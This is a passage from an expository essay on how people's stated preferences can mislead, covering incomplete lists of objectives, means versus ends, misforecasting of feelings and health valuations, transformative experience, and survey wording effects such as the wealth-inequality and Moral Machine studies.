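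These ratings show that the students did not call everything important. They are less helpful for showing where an objective came from. Mentoring was not on the master list, so nobody could have ticked it carelessly. A student who had picked up an objective from the list could also sincerely rate it highly five days later.

The matching step creates errors in both directions. A student who wrote "get a good job" might not match it to "enhances my resume", even though a better resume helps her get a job, and her list would then look less complete than it was. Other students matched very generously. One treated "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same as "helps me make good networking contacts." The researchers think generous matching was the bigger problem, which would mean the figures understate how much people missed. They also acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions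 lead to worse decisions.

In later experiments, the same researchers got people to add objectives without showing them any, which is a better way to separate reminding from suggesting.

### Thinking too narrowly, or not for long enough

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, considered two reasons why people leave out so many objectives. They may think too narrowly, staying with one kind of objective, such as financial ones, or too shallowly, stopping before they have run out of objectives of any kind.

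The researchers first asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, and then to explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable answers, 49 percent described narrow thinking and 36 percent shallow thinking. But people may not know why they didn't think of something, and the students had read in the question that people are often surprised by how much they miss.

The researchers then sorted each master list from their earlier studies into four categories. For each student, they ranked the categories by how many objectives she had thought of in each. If categories made no difference, she should have thought of the same proportion of her relevant objectives in all four. In the first study, students would then have averaged 1.84 objectives in their top-ranked category and 1.36 in their bottom-ranked one, but they actually averaged 2.60 and 0.58.

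Bond and colleagues took this as strong evidence of narrow thinking, but ranking the categories afterwards creates a gap of this kind by itself. Suppose a student has three relevant objectives in each category, and a coin toss decides whether she thinks of each one. The prediction is 1.5 per category, but she will think of 2.35 on average in her best category and 0.65 in her worst, because those categories are chosen for having the most and the fewest. Her best category is then 0.85 above the prediction, compared with 0.76 for the real students, so chance could account for much or all of the result.

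In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then turned to a page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more. A week later they rated the additions almost as highly as their original objectives, at 7.3 compared with 7.7. They had made these additions before seeing any master list, so people can think of at least some of what they leave out without anyone naming it. But the students also had a second chance to think, which may have helped them more than the headings did.

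In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one chance to list their objectives. Those with a blank page wrote 9.2 on average, and those with headings wrote 12.7. But when they saw the master list, students in each group recognised another 7.9 on average. The headings seem to have led people to write more detailed lists that didn't cover a wider range of objectives.

A third group started with four printed examples, including "school reputation", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation". After an adjustment for the examples, these students wrote about as many objectives as those with a blank page, but they later recognised 10.8 on the master list. Some of that difference would disappear if students forgot to match the printed examples. Still, psychologists have found in memory experiments that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Examples meant to help may keep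 people thinking about reputation when they also care about cost.

In the last experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts included a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives on the first attempt.

| Prompt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
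| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Inviting people to check their lists did very little. The warning led to five times as many additions, and higher targets also led to more, though people who had to add nine usually fell short. Adding headings to the warning made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance. This suggests that stopping too early is the larger problem. Students who had already chosen an internship listed no more than those still looking, so having been through the decision didn't help either.

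On average, the students rated the objectives they had added as highly as their original ones. But the warning had told them that the objectives people miss are as important to them as the ones they list, so they may have been repeating what they had read. The dissertation study avoids this problem, though only 16 of its students added anything. Telling people to list nine more objectives could also lead them to invent some. Together, the experiments are good evidence that first lists are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the missing objectives matter as much as the listed ones.

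Prompts may work less well outside business schools. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, questioned 71 people with a stake in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. Without help, they named 3.3 objectives on average. Neither headings nor an exercise in taking another perspective increased this substantially, but a master list raised the average to 12. The list was the most effective aid, but also the one most likely to suggest objectives that people didn't already have.

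The order of the steps can limit that risk. Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list on their own, then try to roughly double it, and look at a master list only at the end. The asker can then see which objectives came from the respondent and which from the master list. The asker can also use other people's answers to build the master list. In the Swiss study, the combined answers of five to nine people covered all 30 to 38 objectives that participants came up with for each decision.

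### Getting the means without the end

A complete list can still mislead if it mixes up what a person wants with how she hopes to get it. In their earlier paper, Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake in the situation at hand, from means objectives, which she wants because they help her achieve something else. One student may want to increase her knowledge only because it will raise her salary, while another enjoys knowing things. Both would write "increase my knowledge" on their lists, but only the first would be just as happy to get the higher salary without learning anything.

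Suppose a woman has had a sore throat for two days and can't sleep because of the pain. She asks her doctor for antibiotics, and he prescribes them. But she has a virus, as do most patients who see a family doctor about a sore throat, according to *Efficacy of Ambroxol lozenges for pharyngitis*. Antibiotics don't act on viruses, so although she got what she asked for, her throat hurts as much as before and she still can't sleep.

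Her request combined a value with a belief: she wanted the pain to stop, and she thought antibiotics would stop it. The doctor heard only her request for antibiotics, so he couldn't tell that the belief was wrong. If he had asked why she wanted them, she could have told him about the pain, and he could have suggested a painkiller. Even for a bacterial infection, according to the same review, antibiotics may shorten the symptoms only from 3.3 days to 2.7, or by about 14 hours.

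Real patients often have this kind of goal in mind. In the interviews reported in *The use of paracetamol for first-line treatment of acute sore throat*, people who saw their doctor about a sore throat mainly wanted pain relief, along with an examination and some idea of how the illness would progress. Many wanted a prescription but did not name a drug.

Some patients ask for antibiotics for reasons other than pain. *Antibiotics for acute respiratory tract infections* reports that 43 percent of patients expected an antibiotic, 58 percent information, 52 percent reassurance and 19 percent pain relief. A patient who wants reassurance might get it from a careful examination, or from a prescription that does nothing for her infection.

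Doctors are not good at guessing what patients want, either. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* reports that doctors' impressions of which patients wanted antibiotics agreed poorly with what the patients said. Among these adults with a bad cough, 46 percent expected antibiotics but only 11 percent asked for them. Their symptoms improved at about the same rate with or without the drugs.

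For each objective on a person's list, Bond and colleagues suggest asking, "Why is this objective important?", though they did not test this question in their experiments. In the example, the woman wants antibiotics to stop the pain, and she wants the pain to stop so that she can sleep. She may want to sleep so that she can do her job, and her job may matter to her for other reasons. The doctor can stop asking why as soon as he reaches something that his treatment can affect and that doesn't depend on a doubtful belief about medicine.

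Separating means from ends also prevents double counting. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, give the example of a self-driving car's response time, which matters because it affects safety. Anyone who scores a car on both response time and safety unintentionally gives safety extra weight. The same can happen with a patient's ratings. Suppose the woman rates antibiotics at 8 and pain relief at 9, and a clinic adds up the ratings of everything a treatment provides. A painkiller alone scores 9 and a painkiller with antibiotics scores 17, even though antibiotics do nothing against a virus.

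## Can people foresee how they would like an outcome?

People can list everything that matters to them, separate their ends from their means, and still ask for something they won't enjoy. Suppose a woman moves to the country because she thinks peace and quiet will make her happy. She gets the quiet she hoped for, but a year later she is no happier than she was in town. She was wrong about how the quiet would make her feel.

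Economists and psychologists treat wanting an outcome and liking it as two kinds of utility. Decision utility is how much a person wants an outcome, judging by what she chooses or says she would give up for it. Experience utility is how good or bad she feels while living with it. Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and Kahneman urged economists to return to that meaning. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) explain in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that he did so because anyone who assumes that people always choose what is best for them can never discover that a choice was a mistake.

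A stated preference expresses wanting. It is a good guide to liking only if the respondent can predict her own feelings.

### Thinking about the weather

Many Americans believe that people are happier in California. *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) tested this belief with 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives. Others rated the life that a student with their values and interests would have at one of the other universities. Both groups rated life overall and 11 aspects of it, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied).

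The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as sex and ethnicity. A minus sign means the Midwest was rated higher.

| Aspect of life | Students rating themselves | Predictions by Midwesterners | Predictions by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
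| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions correctly predicted that Californians would like their winters much more. They also expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives, but there was no difference in life satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are attending to. A student in Ohio who imagines living in Los Angeles thinks about the sunshine because that is what would change, while a student who already lives there thinks about her exams and her friends.

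The importance ratings support this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the importance of climate at 3.28 on average for someone in the other region and 3.06 for someone in their own. The expected advantage of California also disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much the students expected the other person to like the winter weather. The same happened with cultural opportunities but not with job prospects. These statistical results are weaker evidence, since a student who already thought that Californians were happier might therefore have rated their weather and culture more generously.

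The Midwestern students were less satisfied with their winters than the Californians were with theirs, so students were not judging their winters against their neighbours'. This weakens another possible explanation for the two regions' equal life satisfaction, which is that people compare their lives with their neighbours' and don't feel lucky to have sunshine if everyone around them has it too.

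Schkade and Kahneman's closing warning that "nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think" is broader than their results justify. The mistake was about 0.6 points on an 11-point scale, and it concerned the weather, which students considered less important than work, money or friends. The researchers concede in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. They also didn't follow anyone who moved, so their results don't show how a particular student from Ohio would have felt in Los Angeles.

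The illusion is a particular problem for surveys, because asking about something makes respondents think about it. In an earlier study that Schkade and Kahneman describe, researchers asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

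### Getting used to it

People also tend to neglect adaptation, the way feelings return towards their usual level after circumstances change. A healthy person imagining paralysis may picture the first weeks after the accident, but someone who has been paralysed for years spends much of the day thinking about other things. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Those who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods were more common than good ones, by 43 percent to 32. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were more common, by 53 percent to 20.

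Ubel, Loewenstein and their colleagues compared healthy people with patients on regular dialysis for kidney failure. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer and recorded their mood when it beeped at random times. The patients' moods were only slightly worse than those of the healthy people.

Patients might say they are more satisfied than they really are. To check, the researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from their clinic, and half that it came from a university surveying people in the area. The two groups reported being equally satisfied. Patients might also use the scale differently, calling a life "good" that they would once have called "bad". But when people with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, they used the scale much as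 healthy people did. They also ranked their own illness as less bad, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people did, which a general shift in ratings cannot explain.

People don't always underestimate how well they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) point out in *After Adversity Strikes* that earlier researchers had not asked people for predictions soon after a misfortune. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients who had recently injured their spinal cords were too hopeful. They expected their health rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but it rose by only 0.06.

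Adaptation may also depend on whether people expect their situation to last. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies, but others are permanent. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients for six months after a colostomy or similar operation. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among patients with permanent openings, but fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those whose openings might be reversed. The researchers suggest that people who expect to recover may put off coming to terms with their condition.

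This evidence is limited. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end. The researchers also excluded answers given after a reversal, so the final figure for the hopeful group came from people who were still waiting, some of whom may have had complications or delays.

### What is a year with a colostomy worth?

Health economists often measure how bad a condition is with a time trade-off question. They ask a person how long a shorter period in full health would have to be for her to consider it as good as a fixed period in poor health. On the resulting scale, full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0.

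Loewenstein and Ubel describe a survey that asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had 120 months to live. How many months would they give up to spend the rest of their lives with a normal bowel? The median answer was 18, which leaves 102 months. If v is the value of living with a colostomy:

120 × v = 102 × 1

v = 102 ÷ 120 = 0.85

Economists use these values to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying the years a person lives by the value of her health. Ten years with a colostomy would count as 8.5 QALYs.

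The calculation assumes that the patient cares about all her years equally. Someone who hates her colostomy but wants to see her grandson leave school in ten years might refuse to give up a single month of life, and her answer would give the colostomy a value of 1, the same as full health.

The colostomy patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies, but the median patient would give up 15 percent of her remaining life to no longer have one. So patients can want to be rid of a condition more than its effect on their mood would suggest. Many dialysis patients in a 1976 study would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, which implies that they valued life on dialysis below 0.5 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

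Healthy people tend to value life with a condition lower than the people who have it do. Former patients may not settle who is right, even though they have lived both ways. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, asked time trade-off questions of 95 people who had a colostomy, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about as low as the public did.

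Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have forgotten what the experience was like and answered from a theory about how bad it must have been. Some evidence supports this. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier quality of life as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten measures. But in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, people who had a hip or knee replaced remembered their earlier health almost exactly as they had described it.

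Former colostomy patients could also be right about their own experience. Their colostomies were all reversible, and if the results of *Happily Hopeless* hold, patients adapt less well to a reversible colostomy. Their time with a colostomy may therefore have been worse than it was for patients who knew theirs was permanent.

The gap between patients and the public also varies with the condition. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease*, both groups valued the same descriptions of a bowel disease. Patients gave a severe form an average value of 0.73 and the public gave it 0.65, while for a mild form the averages were 0.87 and 0.88. Part of the difference arose because 30 percent of the patients, but only 10 percent of the public, would not give up any time to avoid the severe form.

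The gap is reversed for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, report that patients in pain gave it lower values than other people did. The researchers had expected healthy people to underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no clear outward sign. A constant ache, for example, is harder to see, and to imagine at its worst, than needing a wheelchair.

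### Whose values should set the budget?

A health service that compares treatments by cost per QALY has to decide whose answers to use. Suppose patients value life with a colostomy at 0.85 and the public values it at 0.70. The table shows how many QALYs two treatments would then provide.

| Treatment | With patients' value | With the public's value |
|---|---|---|
| Restores normal bowel function to someone with ten years to live | 1.5 | 3 |
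| Gives someone with a permanent colostomy ten more years | 8.5 | 7 |

The public's value makes a cure look twice as worthwhile but makes saving the life of someone who cannot be cured look less worthwhile, so neither choice is more generous to all patients.

The best argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. Other people have to guess, and they may fall for the focusing illusion. *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that standard surveys ask people to imagine health states they have probably never experienced, from abstract descriptions and in very little time. Some respondents may simplify the task by considering only some of the problems described. If the public underestimates pain, a budget based on the public's values will include too little for pain relief.

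Supporters of using the public's values reply that the public pays for care, through taxes or insurance premiums, and that anyone may become ill. Like people buying insurance, citizens have to decide which risks to cover before they know what will happen to them, while patients have a stake in the treatment of their own disease. These are good reasons to let the public decide how much to spend and which patients should come first. But paying for care and being at risk of illness don't teach healthy people what it is like to live with a colostomy, which they have to judge when they answer the time trade-off question.

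Adaptation is a better argument against relying on patients. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government that measured only happiness might treat a rise in the number of people with paraplegia as almost harmless. People care about being able to do things, even if losing an ability barely affects their mood. A man who used to climb mountains may be cheerful in a wheelchair because he has taken up chess, but he has still lost the ability to climb.

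This argument is strong against measuring patients' moods but weaker against using their time trade-offs, because patients who would give up 18 months out of 120 are reporting a loss. But adaptation could still lead patients to rate their condition too highly in these trade-offs. If the climber has stopped caring about mountains, he will give up less time to walk again than he would have in the week after his accident.

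Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an attempt to correct healthy people's predictions. Researchers asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher, but the exercise had no significant effect on how much time they would give up to avoid such conditions. The gap between patients and the public may therefore not be purely an error about future happiness. People may care about their health for other reasons, or they may answer time trade-off questions without thinking much about happiness. According to *It must be awful for them*, patients and healthy people may also judge the same condition from different starting points, in which case neither group has to be wrong.

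Health services usually ask patients to describe their health on a questionnaire, then use the public's values for the states they describe. The widely used EQ-5D covers five aspects of health, including mobility, pain and anxiety. A version with three levels for each aspect describes 243 states. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. When a patient reports extreme pain, the value used in the calculation therefore comes largely from people who are not in extreme pain. Loewenstein and Ubel noted in 2008 that British decisions about paying for new drugs relied on the public's values in this way. They favour combining evidence about what people want with evidence about how they feel, in a way that depends on the decision.

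### Experiences that change the person who judges them

The colostomy studies assume that better information would help people predict how they would feel, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences it can't. In her 2014 book, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as another.

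*Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate, sets out Paul's argument. Paul assumes that a rational person compares the expected values of her options, weighting how good each outcome would be for her by how likely it is. How good it would be to have a child depends partly on what it is like to be a parent. Paul thinks that a person can judge this only by imagining it, and that she can't imagine it without having had an experience of that kind. On this view, a childless woman may know that she has a 90 percent chance of having a healthy baby, but she can't calculate the expected value because she doesn't know how good that outcome would be for her.

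A choice can also change what a person cares about. Suppose a woman now loves travel and solitude, and would be glad in ten years that she had stayed childless. If she had a child, she might come to care about the child above everything else and be equally glad of that. Her own judgement can't settle which choice would make her better off, because that judgement depends on which choice she makes. *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) argues that this makes people's own judgement an indeterminate test of some laws and policies.

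Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that offers an experience almost nobody has had before entering. Thousands of customers have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. A new visitor has no idea what will happen inside, but she has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know they should avoid torture.

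Paul finds it bizarre to rely on other people's reports when deciding whether to have a child. She describes Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides not to have one because she knows that staying childless will maximize her utility. Paul thinks Sally is ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues answer that Sally has learned something about those preferences. If other people's reports are good evidence that she would dislike being a parent, she can take them into account and still be choosing for herself.

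This seems right, but the reports are harder to use when people disagree. In a hypothetical example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't tell which figure applies to her. She may also differ from other parents in ways that nobody has recorded. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such evidence can make a choice difficult, but the same problem arises with experiences that aren't transformative.

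Psychological evidence also casts doubt on Paul's claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predicted their feelings about such experiences no worse than about familiar ones. But even if people could predict their feelings accurately, the experience could still change what they care about. The customers leave the Mystery Closet with the same tastes they had before, while parents who say they are glad to have children may be judging by priorities that parenthood gave them.

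The same is true of people who live with an illness. If a patient tells a keen swimmer that life with a colostomy is fine, the swimmer learns that she would probably be happier with one than she feared. But if the patient is content partly because of having lost interest in swimming, the swimmer still has to decide how much weight to give to contentment that depends on no longer caring about something she now loves.

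## What goes wrong when the asker has not thought the problem through?

Many respondents, unlike the swimmer trying to imagine life with a colostomy, don't know what they have to judge, because the asker has left something out of the question, offered a poor choice of answers, or never decided what the answer is for. This can happen even when nobody wants a particular result.

### Four ways to influence an answer

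In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein grouped the ways an asker can shape a respondent's answers into four categories: defining the issue, controlling her perspective, changing her confidence in her answer, and changing the respondent herself.

An asker defines the issue by choosing what to ask about. McCall (2013), in *Americans Aren't Naive*, complains that American pollsters rarely ask about income inequality. They ask about taxes and welfare instead, and because these are not always popular, observers wrongly conclude that Americans don't care about inequality. But a person can dislike both the gap between rich and poor and the government's way of closing it. In surveys that did ask about inequality, a majority had agreed since at least the late 1980s that income differences were too large.

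The answer options also define the issue. In one American survey, about 40 percent of adults said that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all". A differently worded question suggested that only 9 or 10 percent thought it was "always right", so the first figure is a poor measure of enthusiastic approval. Most of the rest of the 40 percent probably saw nothing wrong with it in itself but thought it advisable only in some circumstances.

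An asker controls which perspective people answer from by addressing them in a particular role. If a council asks a man, as a driver, about a lower speed limit, he thinks of the minutes he would lose, but if it asks him as a father, he thinks of his daughter's walk to school. He holds both views sincerely, but a council that has not noticed this will report whichever one its question prompted as his opinion.

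An asker can change how confident people are in their answers without changing the answers themselves. Suppose a patient hesitantly gives each of six treatments a score out of 100, and her clinic hands her a neat chart headed "Your priorities". She may then think her views are more settled than they were when she filled in the form. Conversely, an asker who keeps saying "Are you sure?" can make someone doubt an answer she was sure of.

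Finally, the asker can change what the respondent thinks. In one online survey about the far future, 403 college-educated Americans read a passage arguing that future generations matter as much as the present one. They then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and "We should do more to help future generations" averaged 6.03. Some respondents may have held this view only because they had just read the passage. The survey had no group that answered without reading it, so we can't tell whether the passage raised the average.

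These influences call for different checks. The asker can give two random halves of a sample different wordings to see whether the definition or the perspective matters. The asker needs a group that doesn't see the reading material to find out whether it has changed people's minds, and has to ask again some weeks later to find out whether the change lasts.

### Filling in what the question leaves out

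People often have to fill in missing details before they can answer a question. Suppose a town asks its residents, "Should we close the high street to cars?" without mentioning buses, deliveries or opening hours. A shopkeeper may assume her suppliers could still reach her, while a man who uses a wheelchair may assume his taxi could not.

*Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) describes two opposite problems in how people interpret a task, which psychologists call construal. When a question gives little detail, people infer missing details to make it real enough to answer. When a choice is rich in detail, as choices in ordinary life are, people ignore some of the detail to make it manageable. Researchers therefore have to find out which details people added or ignored.

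Adding up answers to different questions can produce a majority for something that has no majority. Suppose 100 residents answer the question about the high street:

- 40 assume that buses will still run, and 30 of them say yes.
- 40 assume that all traffic will stop, and 20 of them say yes.
- 20 assume that the street will close only on Sundays, and 18 of them say yes.

The town reports 68 percent support. If it then stops all traffic every day, and the other residents feel the same way about this as the middle group, only 50 percent will support what it has done. The real figure could be higher or lower, since people who dislike the idea may be more likely to assume the worst version of it.

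Fischhoff and colleagues point out that people who misunderstand or mistrust a proposed transaction may evaluate a different offer from the one the researcher made. Many respondents to the Exxon Valdez survey did this when they doubted that escort ships would prevent a spill. This is a nuisance for a researcher who just wants a number, but asking respondents what they had in mind can show how people make sense of a choice.

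The obvious remedy is to add the missing details. The town could say that buses and taxis will still run and that deliveries must finish by ten. But somebody at the town hall first has to decide what the plan is, and when a question is vague, often nobody has. A long description also gives people more to ignore. It makes sense to try the question on a few residents first and ask each to describe the street she pictured.

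### How equal should wealth be?

In *Building a Better America*, Norton and Ariely (2011) wanted to bring the wishes of ordinary Americans into debates about tax and welfare. In December 2005 they surveyed 5,522 people, drawn at random from a large online panel. They defined wealth as what a person owns minus what she owes. They asked what percentage of the country's wealth each fifth of the population, ranked by wealth, held and what percentage it should ideally hold.

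People thought the richest fifth held about 59 percent of the wealth and wanted it to hold 32 percent. It actually held about 84 percent. According to Harvard Magazine's *Michael Norton of HBS studies wealth inequality perceptions and preferences* (2011), people wanted the poorest fifth to hold about 10 percent, but it held 0.1 percent.

Each fifth contains the same number of households, so these percentages also determine how much richer the average household at the top would be:

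share of richest fifth ÷ share of poorest fifth = average wealth in richest fifth ÷ average wealth in poorest fifth

In the ideal distribution, the richest fifth of households owns 32 percent of the wealth and the poorest fifth owns 10 percent, a ratio of 3.2. Suppose households own $500,000 on average. An average household from each fifth would then make five households with $2.5 million in total, of which the richest would have $800,000 and the poorest $250,000. The poorest fifth of a real country includes many people who have just left college with debts and no savings, so giving its average household $250,000 would take an extraordinary change. Probably few respondents knew they were asking for this.

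Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that asking for percentages was the problem. To estimate the share of wealth held by a fifth of the population, a respondent has to turn what she knows about rich and poor households into totals and compare those with the wealth of the whole country. Eriksson and Simpson asked instead for the average household wealth in each fifth, in dollars. When they asked about the ideal distribution both ways, the ratio between the top and bottom fifths was 4 to 1 in percentages and 50 to 1 in averages.

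In a later study, they recruited 300 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked them both kinds of question. The table gives the mean of the percentages but the median of the dollar amounts, because a few extreme dollar answers would have distorted the mean.

| Question | Richest fifth | Poorest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current share of wealth | 61.4% | 3.1% | 20 to 1 |
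| Current average wealth | $1,500,000 | $6,000 | 250 to 1 |
| Ideal share of wealth | 37.5% | 9.4% | 4 to 1 |
| Ideal average wealth | $1,000,000 | $25,000 | 40 to 1 |

The ideal ratio and the ideal dollar amounts are inconsistent. If the richest households should have $1,000,000 on average, a ratio of 4 to 1 would give the poorest $250,000, ten times what the same people said when they answered in dollars.

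Eriksson and Simpson's explanation is that people anchor on an equal split of 20 percent for each fifth and don't move far enough away from it. Norton and Ariely may have encouraged this in their original instructions by telling people to enter 20 percent for every fifth if they wanted perfect equality, or 100 percent for one fifth if they thought it should own everything.

To test the explanation, Eriksson and Simpson also asked about teachers' salaries, which differ little, and visits to web pages, which differ enormously. If percentages reflected what people knew, the answers for the two should have been very different. But the percentages gave ratios between 5 to 1 and 21 to 1 for wealth, salaries and web pages. The averages gave 2.4 to 1 for salaries and roughly 1,000 to 1 for wealth and web pages, which is much closer to the truth. The percentages made salaries look more unequal than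 the averages did, so people may start from a picture of moderate inequality instead of an equal split. Either way, the inequality people report depends heavily on whether they are asked for percentages or averages.

That is good evidence about what people believe, because researchers can check beliefs against the facts, but there are no facts to check an ideal against. Eriksson and Simpson therefore explained to the 300 people how percentages relate to averages and asked which ratio better reflected their views. For the current distribution, 70 percent chose the more unequal ratio. For the ideal, 57 percent chose 50 to 1 and the rest chose 4 to 1.

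A 57 to 43 split does not clearly favor either measure. People also had only two ratios to choose from, so someone who wanted 10 to 1 had to pick a figure she disagreed with. Fifty-eight percent admitted that they had not seen the connection between the two kinds of question, but another 18 percent wrongly said their answers had been consistent, so some people may still have been confused when they made the final choice.

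Asking for averages in dollars lets respondents choose amounts that don't add up to the country's actual wealth. Percentages have to add up to 100, so a respondent who gives more to the poor must take it from someone else. The ideal distribution in the table takes $500,000 from each household in the top fifth and gives $19,000 to each household in the bottom fifth. Unless the three fifths in between receive the rest, much of the country's wealth disappears. A respondent can also make everyone richer, without deciding how to divide the wealth that exists.

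Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, replied that the new results did not challenge their conclusion that Americans want less inequality. The table supports them on this point. People's ideal ratio was a fifth of the ratio they thought existed when they answered in percentages (4 versus 20), and about a sixth when they answered in averages (40 versus 250). Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality*, answered that the percentage question was too difficult to produce meaningful results. They also disputed the claim that people with different politics want nearly the same thing.

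Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Americans say they want wealth to be more equal whichever question they are asked. But their answer about how equal it should be changes tenfold with the wording, so it would be a mistake to design a tax around either figure.

Norton and Ariely also had evidence that required no arithmetic from respondents. They showed people unlabelled pie charts and asked which country they would rather join if they might end up anywhere in it, from richest to poorest. Ninety-two percent preferred a chart based on Sweden to one based on the United States. But the Swedish chart showed income rather than wealth, because Sweden's wealth is also very unequal and would have made the contrast less clear. The instructions also gave respondents a reason to choose the country where the poor have more, since they might end up poor themselves. A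 voter usually knows roughly where she stands, so she may not have that reason.

Even among people who had voted for George W. Bush, 90 percent chose the Swedish chart. Yet Harvard Magazine's *What We Know About Wealth* reports that Norton thought most of them would probably have said no if asked, "Do you support wealth redistribution to reduce inequality?" A pollster who asks only about the outcome can conclude that people support a policy when they only wish for equality, which is the reverse of McCall's complaint.

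### Whom should a driverless car spare?

Sometimes an asker leaves out the answer that many people would have given. Edmond Awad and his colleagues built a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors chose which of two groups of people a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. The groups differed in traits such as age, sex and social status. In 2018 the researchers reported about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Sparing more people over fewer and the young over the old were among the strongest preferences.

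A visitor who thought a car should ignore people's ages could not say so. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published an experiment that added the option of treating the two groups equally. Given this option, most people wanted cars to ignore personal characteristics such as age, sex and status.

The change is easier to understand with an example. Suppose 100 people have to choose between sparing a child and sparing an old man, and 80 spare the child. At least two very different publics could produce this result:

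- Sixty people firmly believe that the child should come first. The other 40 want equal treatment, so they pick at random, and 20 of them happen to pick the child.
- All 100 want equal treatment, but when they have to pick someone, 80 lean slightly towards the child.

If the researchers add an option for equal treatment, 40 people will choose it in the first case and all 100 in the second. A government deciding whether cars may take age into account at all needs to know which case applies to its public, and it cannot learn this from the original question.

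One defence of the forced choice is that people who don't care about age should spare the child about half the time, so their answers will cancel out. A strong average preference for the young must therefore come from people who lean that way when they have to choose. Another defence is that the car in the example has to hit someone, so wanting equal treatment doesn't settle what it should do.

The added option can also be read in several ways. Treating people equally could mean that the car picks at random, that it always stays in its lane, or that its makers never let it detect a person's age, and different people would die under these rules. Equality is an appealing word, and some respondents may have chosen it to avoid an unpleasant decision. Bigman and Gray's result is good evidence that the forced choice hid a widely shared objection, but a manufacturer would still have to ask people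 which kind of equal treatment they meant.

### Agreeing with agreeable statements

People tend to agree with a statement that sounds good, particularly if they have not thought about it before. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. It is likely with questions about the distant future, because few people have already formed an opinion and the statements often sound kind. It is hard to reject the statement "People in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today" without seeming callous, and its average rating in the survey of 403 Americans was 5.79 out of 7.

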